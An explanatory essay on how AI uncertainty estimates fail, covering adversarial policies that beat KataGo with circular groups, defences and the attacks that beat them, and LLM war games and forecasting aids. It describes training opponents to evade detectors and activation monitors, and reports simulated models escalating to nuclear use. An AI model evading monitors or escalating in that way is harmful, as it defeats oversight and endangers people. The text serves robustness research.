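KataGo's best-known weakness involves groups of stones that form closed loops. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, and a group with two secure holes, called eyes, is safe. Players usually judge whether an eye is secure by counting how many of its four diagonal points the opponent holds. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer explained in March 2026 that this rule fails for loops. Loops are very rare in the training games, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and misjudges them.

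### An adversary that amateurs can beat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They could run the network on any position but could not inspect its weights. The adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with an early, weak version. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

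The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about passing, and the same adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it learned to steer KataGo into building a large circular group and then capture that group. Training this second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

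| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo was already much stronger than any human when searching 4,096 positions a move. Searching 10 million positions took over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

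The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat a later KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

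### Confident until the capture

In the games it lost to this adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the capture. In some games it fluctuated widely before settling on a loss. The adversary's own estimates were less extreme and changed more slowly.

A win estimate can be well calibrated in self-play and still fail badly against an opponent who exploits its errors. Suppose the Go program KataGo wins 990 of every 1,000 self-play games in which it reports a 99% chance of winning. If the ten losses share a feature that an opponent can reproduce, the opponent can play that kind of game every time, and KataGo will lose almost all of them while still reporting 99%. Calibration is an average over a particular mix of situations, and the opponent can change how often each one occurs. Conformal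 prediction loses its coverage guarantee for the same reason.

An ensemble of Go programs might not have detected the attack either. People have used circular groups to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so programs from different teams shared the weakness. The programs still differed in detail. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, though predicting their moves with KataGo's network also put it at a disadvantage. Disagreement between programs could have exposed some attacks designed for just one of them, at least until an opponent trained against the whole ensemble.

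### Random and chosen novelty

Suppose the drone's system is both wrong and highly confident in one situation out of a million. If each delivery involves 1,000 independent decisions, such a situation will arise by chance about once in 1,000 deliveries. An opponent who owns a copy of the system can test situations in private, with a 63% chance of finding a failure in a million random tries and a 95% chance in three million. The opponent can then recreate that failure on every delivery.

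A trained adversary needs far fewer tries than random search to find a situation the system handles badly, because it uses each partial success to guide the next attempt. A planner does something similar by accident when it searches for the highest-rated plan and picks one that its own model has overrated.

With an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in place, the opponent must find an input that both causes an error and gets a low OOD score. If the detector catches 95% of the harmful situations, only one situation in 20 million is both harmful and undetected, so random search takes 20 times as long. Even so, a detector that stops 95% of accidents may stop very few attacks.

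An opponent with a copy of the detector can compute any of the scores described earlier and search for inputs that get misleading scores. Image classifiers are known to fail on pictures altered slightly to fool them, and a score computed from a classifier's outputs or features is vulnerable to the same kind of alteration.

An opponent could also alter familiar inputs so that they set off alarms. This could halt a fleet that requests help whenever it is uncertain, much as the blackout halted Waymo's cars.

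Keeping a network secret offers limited protection. The expert who beat the online KataGo bot had no access to its network, and others have since beaten closed programs with the same idea.

KataGo's internal activity contained a possible warning. Wang and colleagues compared two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed a loop on one of them. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to the difference, but earlier layers showed no comparable change. A monitor on those channels might have flagged the loops, although the researchers used the channels to study the failure, not to build a monitor. An opponent could also train against such a monitor to find a variant that doesn't strongly activate those channels.

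### Defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network that searched only 32 positions a move. The developer lightvector wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that an early patched network had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the capture. It would take further rounds of training for the improvement to spread to earlier positions, where KataGo could still avoid the trap.

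Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the patched network, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions a move. Researchers continued to find new attacks as KataGo's developers added more attack positions. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network.

Tseng and colleagues tested two further defences. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of games. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional network's focus on small neighbourhoods of the board. The table shows how each version did against an adversary trained after the defence was in place.

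| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known attacks in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Known attacks in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attacks in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known attacks in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

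The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. All the attacks in it used circular groups. The variants differed in ways a human defender would barely notice, such as the size of the loop or the stones inside it.

Another adversary exploited a flaw involving Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of the rule. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions a move. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions for these positions were the same under every version of the rule. The version matters in so few ordinary positions that the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

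### What has been tried since

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers so that the network could relate distant parts of the board. Ju and colleagues had the 2022 adversary play from 24 openings that already contained a circular pattern. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. The mixed design helps against the old attack, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, which is the test that earlier defences failed.

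In the March 2026 interview, KataGo's developer said that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, thanks to added examples, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The loops vary in size, in the eyes and empty points of each group, and in how the surrounding groups are fighting. Ten such features with three values each would give 59,049 kinds of position. Each adversary tends to settle on one or two flaws that work and leaves the rest undiscovered, so fixing those flaws gives little protection against the next adversary.

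KataGo also released strong transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but it covers only ordinary analysis. The 2024 transformer lost to a trained adversary, so the change of architecture alone gives little reason to expect the new networks to resist one.

A defence also has to withstand attacks tuned to it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 configurations of one attack method. The most damaging 5% for each agent, about 22 configurations, overlapped little with those for the other agents. Developers are therefore likely to overestimate a new defence if they test it only on attacks that beat the old one.

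### Raising the cost of an attack

These defences did make KataGo harder to beat. To win 47% of games against the patched network of May 2023, the adversary needed about 50% more training than it had needed to win 97% against the original. Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training of this kind could make an attack impractical to find.

More search also helps, especially in combination with training. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the nine-round version, using less than 5% of that version's computing power. It won 81% of games when the nine-round version searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% at 4,096. With little search, the nine rounds of training gave no visible protection. At 256 positions a move, this adversary learned to win sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended network.

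Over the nine rounds, the defender used 18 times as much computing power to train adversaries to find attacks as it did to train KataGo to resist them. Faster ways of finding attacks would therefore let defenders train against many more of them, although attackers could use the same methods.

Training against more varied opponents may do better. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version switches from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. If it trains against all its past versions, its overall mix of moves approaches one third of each, which no opponent can exploit. The nine-round KataGo trained on games from earlier rounds, but each adversary was a modified copy of the one before, and all used loops.

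Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both recommend methods that either maintain a population of different players or aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. The second kind has produced strong programs for poker and Stratego, but neither team tested it in Go. Tseng et al. also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an opponent looks for an exploit. KataGo stayed fixed while each adversary trained, which gave the adversary a considerable advantage.

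Research on other games provides some evidence for varied training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that selects opponents and environments together, since an opponent may expose a weakness only in certain environments. In games where players can gain by cooperating, an adversary can also lower a victim's reward without finding any weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the example of a coin-collecting game in which an ordinary adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins. When adversaries were required to play rationally, they found real weaknesses, and agents that trained against them became more robust to new attacks of the same kinds.

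## Can reported uncertainty guide strategy in a situation without precedent?

KataGo learned from over 95 million games and still misjudged positions that an opponent chose. A government in a new kind of crisis has far fewer past cases to learn from. Suppose an island country imports its fuel through one strait, and a hostile neighbour threatens to close it. The government considers sending warships to escort the tankers. An AI planning aid reports a 10% chance that the neighbour would respond by closing the strait.

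### What sets strategy apart

Few past cases resemble this one, and the answer depends largely on which cases are chosen. Suppose the aid finds 20 earlier standoffs over shipping, 2 of which ended in a closure, for a rate of 10%. If only the 4 standoffs with naval escorts seem relevant, and both closures were among them, the rate is 50%.

The results of a strategy also arrive late. A drone's landing succeeds or fails within seconds, but an escort could keep the strait open this year and start an arms race that closes it ten years later. By then the result is of little use for correcting the aid.

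The neighbour reacts to what the government does, and may lay mines once it learns of the escort. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a warning that the strait is 70% likely to close persuades the government to negotiate, and the strait stays open, the warning will look less accurate, however useful it was.

Some possible outcomes are missing from the aid's list. If it lists only a closure, harassment of tankers and calm, their probabilities add up to 100% and leave none for a cyberattack on the fuel terminal. The KnowNo robot had an extra answer for options not listed, but its designers had 400 labelled examples with which to set their threshold, and no comparable set exists for blockades.

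### Why one event cannot test a probability

If the strait stays open, that fits the forecast of a 10% chance of closure, but it would also fit a forecast of 1% or 40%. If a second aid had forecast 40%, it would have given the actual outcome a probability of 60%, compared with 90% from the first aid, so the evidence would favour the first by only 1.5 to 1.

Testing calibration takes many events. Suppose a decision aid makes 20 independent forecasts at 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. A reviewer who rejects the 90% figure after five or more misses will catch the overconfidence only 59% of the time, and would wrongly reject a well-calibrated aid 4% of the time. With one major crisis a year, collecting enough forecasts for even this weak test would take 20 years.

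Perfect calibration doesn't determine a single correct probability. Suppose half of all standoffs end in a closure. One aid assigns every standoff a 50% chance of closure. Another assigns 90% to half of the standoffs and 10% to the rest, and closures occur at those rates in each group. Both aids are calibrated, but for this strait the first gives 50% and the second gives 10%.

Before they know the outcome, planners can check whether an aid's probabilities are consistent with each other. If it gives a 10% chance of closure, it should give a 90% chance of no closure. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search, using yes-or-no questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark. When they asked about an event and its opposite separately, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed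 from 100% by about 22 percentage points (a mean squared gap of 0.047).

Yuan and colleagues then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. The typical gap fell to about 7 points, and the forecasts' squared error (Brier score) fell by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was under 3%. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since an untrained language model made the forecasts perfectly consistent and 4% less accurate.

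### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people often describe with the same words. For Knight, risk means chances that someone can calculate, as with dice, or measure by counting similar cases, as a fire insurer does. Uncertainty means the case is too unusual to group with others, so people have to rely on judgement.

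An ensemble can estimate epistemic uncertainty because somebody has already chosen the candidate models. But under Knight's uncertainty, nobody can say with authority which models belong in the ensemble or how much weight each should get.

Followers of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage object that a number is always available, because they treat a probability as a measure of how someone would bet, and people can bet on an event that has never happened. An aid can report 10% for the strait, but Knight's distinction still matters because it concerns the support behind the number. A 10% failure rate for a drone can rest on 1,000 landings, while no such record supports the 10% for the strait. The government should therefore ask whether it would choose differently if the figure were 2% or 40%.

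### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both sides completed the same steps before either saw the other's move:

1. **Reflect.** The model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own forecasting ability.
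2. **Forecast.** It predicts the opponent's next action and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.
3. **Act.** It announces an intention, chooses an action that may be different, and explains how that action relates to its forecast.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, with the first nuclear strike at 450, but showed the models only descriptions of the actions. The table shows how well each model predicted its opponents. A positive bias means that opponents were more aggressive than predicted.

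| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The uneven scale makes these errors hard to interpret. Diplomatic protests have a value of 3 and border incursions 50, so a model that predicted a protest when an incursion occurred is still within 50 points. Adjacent nuclear options can be 150 points apart.

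Some of the worst errors came when an opponent's behaviour changed. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, partly because opponents expected more restraint. On turn 19 of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would order an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into full strategic nuclear war.

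Payne does not compare the models' stated confidence with their results, so the games don't show whether high-confidence forecasts were right more often. The models wrote perceptive comments about their own limits, but these comments often had little effect on their choices. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn threatened the opponent's cities with nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could calibrate its uncertainty but had not used that ability to improve its predictions.

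At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Payne counts every action valued at 450 or more as reaching this level, but two of these actions are threats, so a few of the games may have involved no strike. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

### What a single set-up leaves out

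GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. The rules also rewarded aggression by giving territory to the side that took the more aggressive action. In one of the deadline scenarios, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

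League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, describe a similar crisis that went differently. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear use began only after the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

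League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. Their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and how players chose moves, and either difference could matter. But the change in Red's behaviour came from an instruction that a designer could have included or omitted without much thought.

The set-up therefore adds uncertainty that isn't reported in any single run. If we treat Payne's 21 games as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for nuclear use runs from about 76% to almost 100%. That interval covers only the variation between games like Payne's, so we can infer little from it about crises with other rules. In League and Dawson's first two versions, for example, the players avoided nuclear use. More games like Payne's would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to a different crisis.

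The choice of model raises the same problem. As League and Dawson point out, every run of one model shares that model's biases, so a thousand runs can give a precise but wrong answer. An aid that simulates the strait crisis 1,000 times and finds 100 closures can report 10% with a small margin of error. If assuming that the neighbour faces a deadline raises the figure to 70%, the government needs to see both figures and that assumption.

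In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) raise the more basic objection that games between language models provide data about language models, rather than about human judgement under pressure, which war games were designed to study. Nobody can check the results against real nuclear wars between states, because there have been none. Panda and Reddie also suspect that models escalate because their training texts discuss threats and resolve far more than ways of ending a crisis.

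League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may explain the escalation better. Both explanations can be true, since an objective might bring out a tendency that the model learned from its texts. Panda and Reddie's objection is a strong reason not to use the 95% to estimate what human leaders would do. It matters less to a government that plans to take advice from one of these models, because the model's own tendencies then affect the decision.

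### How good AI forecasts are in 2026

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

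The benchmark result has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with an interest in the matter, but the institute lists the same limitation. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that for questions taken from prediction markets, entrants are given the current market price. By 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. The Metaculus Cup avoids the first problem because people and machines competed on the same questions at the same time.

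These rankings reflect overall accuracy, and an accurate forecaster can still be miscalibrated. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that adjusting the probabilities from two earlier quarterly tournaments with a single fitted curve improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The adjustment barely changes how forecasts rank, so the improvement comes from better calibration. An improvement of this size corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

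The same kind of adjustment made Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster 1.7% less accurate on later questions. Either the forecaster had little consistent bias to correct, or its bias had changed by the time of the test.

The models also differ in how often they report their own mistakes. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models on all 104 matches of the tournament and found that, on picks that had turned out wrong, the rate of self-reported errors ranged from 36% to 86%.

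Researchers mostly test short-term forecasts because they need to know the outcomes to score them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, the system gave a 7% chance and listed obstacles that medicine and public health would have to overcome. Readers can examine that reasoning now, but nobody can score the forecast for years.

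A planner needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a closure if the government sends an escort. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think the systems have improved but still trail superforecasters on these questions.

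Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a planner what effect an action would have. Governments tend to send escorts when a closure already looks likely, so closures may be more common after escorts even if the escorts prevent some of them. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study whether AI can distinguish cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results.

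### Forecasts at sudden breaks

A forecaster that relies on past frequencies can be accurate for years and then miss the most important change. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave two older models only a country's name and the dates, and tested whether they could predict if deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level within 30 days. In four countries with heavy English-language news coverage, including Israel and Iran, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred. In seven countries with little coverage, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases.

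A simple statistical model that used 11 features of recent violence, but not the country's identity, caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed. It also raised 17 false alarms. Giving the two language models recent event counts helped GPT-4o catch three of the five but made both worse overall. Current forecasting systems use news reports and are much stronger than these models, so the result is mainly a warning about judging a situation by its category.

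Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, studied newer models during the war that began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 moments in the first days of the crisis, gave the models only news from before each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The day before the first strikes, all the models recognised that an attack might be close. But when asked whether Washington would put sanctions first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated that outcome much less likely.

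The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many governments. They first expected the war to be contained quickly, then moved towards predicting a long conflict. Li and colleagues present their work mainly as a study of reasoning, and one war cannot establish how well forecasts are calibrated in situations without precedent in general.

Forecasts of AI progress are another example. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI then solved one. This miss alone proves little, since a 5% event should happen one time in 20, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts regard the misses as a single correlated error, while others suspect that past frequencies are a poor guide in a field that changes this quickly.

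### Plans that hold up when the forecast is wrong

Robust decision making looks for a plan that does tolerably well under many different assumptions, instead of the best plan under one. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, a US research organisation, set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners who use it typically repeat these steps:

1. Propose several plans.
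2. Run each plan through a model many times with different assumptions, often thousands of combinations.
3. Find the conditions under which each plan fails.
4. Revise the plans to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

A common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan in the same scenario. Here are invented costs in billions for the island government, with the regret in brackets.

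| Plan | Strait stays open | Closed for a month | Closed for a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 (0) | 15 (0) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Build a fuel reserve | 15 (15) | 17 (2) | 55 (15) | 15 |
| Build an undersea pipeline | 35 (35) | 36 (21) | 40 (0) | 35 |

The reserve isn't the cheapest plan in any scenario, but it never costs over 15 billion more than the cheapest one. A government that wanted to limit its largest regret would build it.

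Probabilities can still help with the choice. Suppose the chance of a month-long closure is 8%. Changing nothing then has the lowest average cost if the chance of a year-long closure is below about 23%. The reserve is cheapest on average between 23% and 57%, and the pipeline above that. The government therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance is 30% or 45%, because the reserve is cheapest either way, but it does need to know whether the chance is nearer 10% or 30%, which is still hard to determine.

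Planners can also choose a strategy that changes as events unfold. The government could build the reserve now, survey a route for the pipeline, and start construction only if the neighbour begins to buy mines. This reduces the need for an accurate forecast today, as long as the warning leaves enough time to build the pipeline.

One criticism is that limiting regret can mean paying a lot to avoid something very unlikely. If the chance of a year-long closure is 2%, changing nothing costs about 3 billion on average and the reserve costs about 16 billion. The largest regret is the same whether that chance is 2% or 50%. Critics in Savage's tradition of subjective probability would rather use a rough estimate of the chance than ignore it. Planners also judge likelihood whenever they exclude a scenario as too far-fetched.

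The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that the choice can also depend on plans that nobody adopts. Suppose planners also consider domestic fuel plants, which would cost 70 billion in the first two scenarios but only 10 billion in a long closure, when their fuel would be valuable. The lowest cost in a long closure falls from 40 billion to 10 billion. The reserve's largest regret rises to 45 billion, the pipeline's stays at 35 billion, and the plants' is 70 billion. The government would therefore switch from the reserve to the pipeline after considering the plants, even though it would not build them.

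If the model leaves something out, such as the cyberattack on the fuel terminal, it will be missing from all of the thousands of simulated runs. The neighbour can also choose the scenario. If it knows the reserve lasts three months, it has a reason to keep the strait closed for four.

### The case for and against AI planning aids

AI tools can do much of the work that robust planning requires. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says that a model can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. It can also look up past frequencies where a person would rely on intuition. Ten yes-or-no assumptions have 1,024 combinations, far more than a team of people would want to consider one by one. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one supplier, Mantic, already gives a large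 American company scenarios for future regulation and has worked for the British government.

*AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. This supports comparing an aid with planners who decide alone, since people also lack precedents and can be overconfident. The size of the gain on a strategic decision is unknown.

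Telling the Future acknowledges that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections. A model's stated confidence can also change with the wording of the request. In Payne's games, no model chose a concession. A decision aid with the same tendency could leave a government unaware of a compromise that its own diplomats would have considered.

Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that language models make poor stand-ins for human players because they have no personal grudges, do not forget things as people do, and do not share a human player's concern for survival. An aid that plays the neighbour's leaders may therefore predict more consistent behaviour than the real leaders would show. Cohen also doubts that models will ever match experts in this role, but current evidence cannot settle that claim.

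An opponent may also have access to the same aid. The neighbour could ask the aid how the island's government would probably respond to each move, then choose one that the aid rates as improbable, much as KataGo's adversaries used its own network against it.

Some of an aid's output is easier to check than its probability, and the government can check it without deciding whether 10% was the right number. If the output includes a forecast that a four-month closure would exhaust the reserve, officials can compare the stock with daily fuel use. If it includes the possibility that the neighbour could attack the terminal instead, engineers can inspect the terminal's defences.
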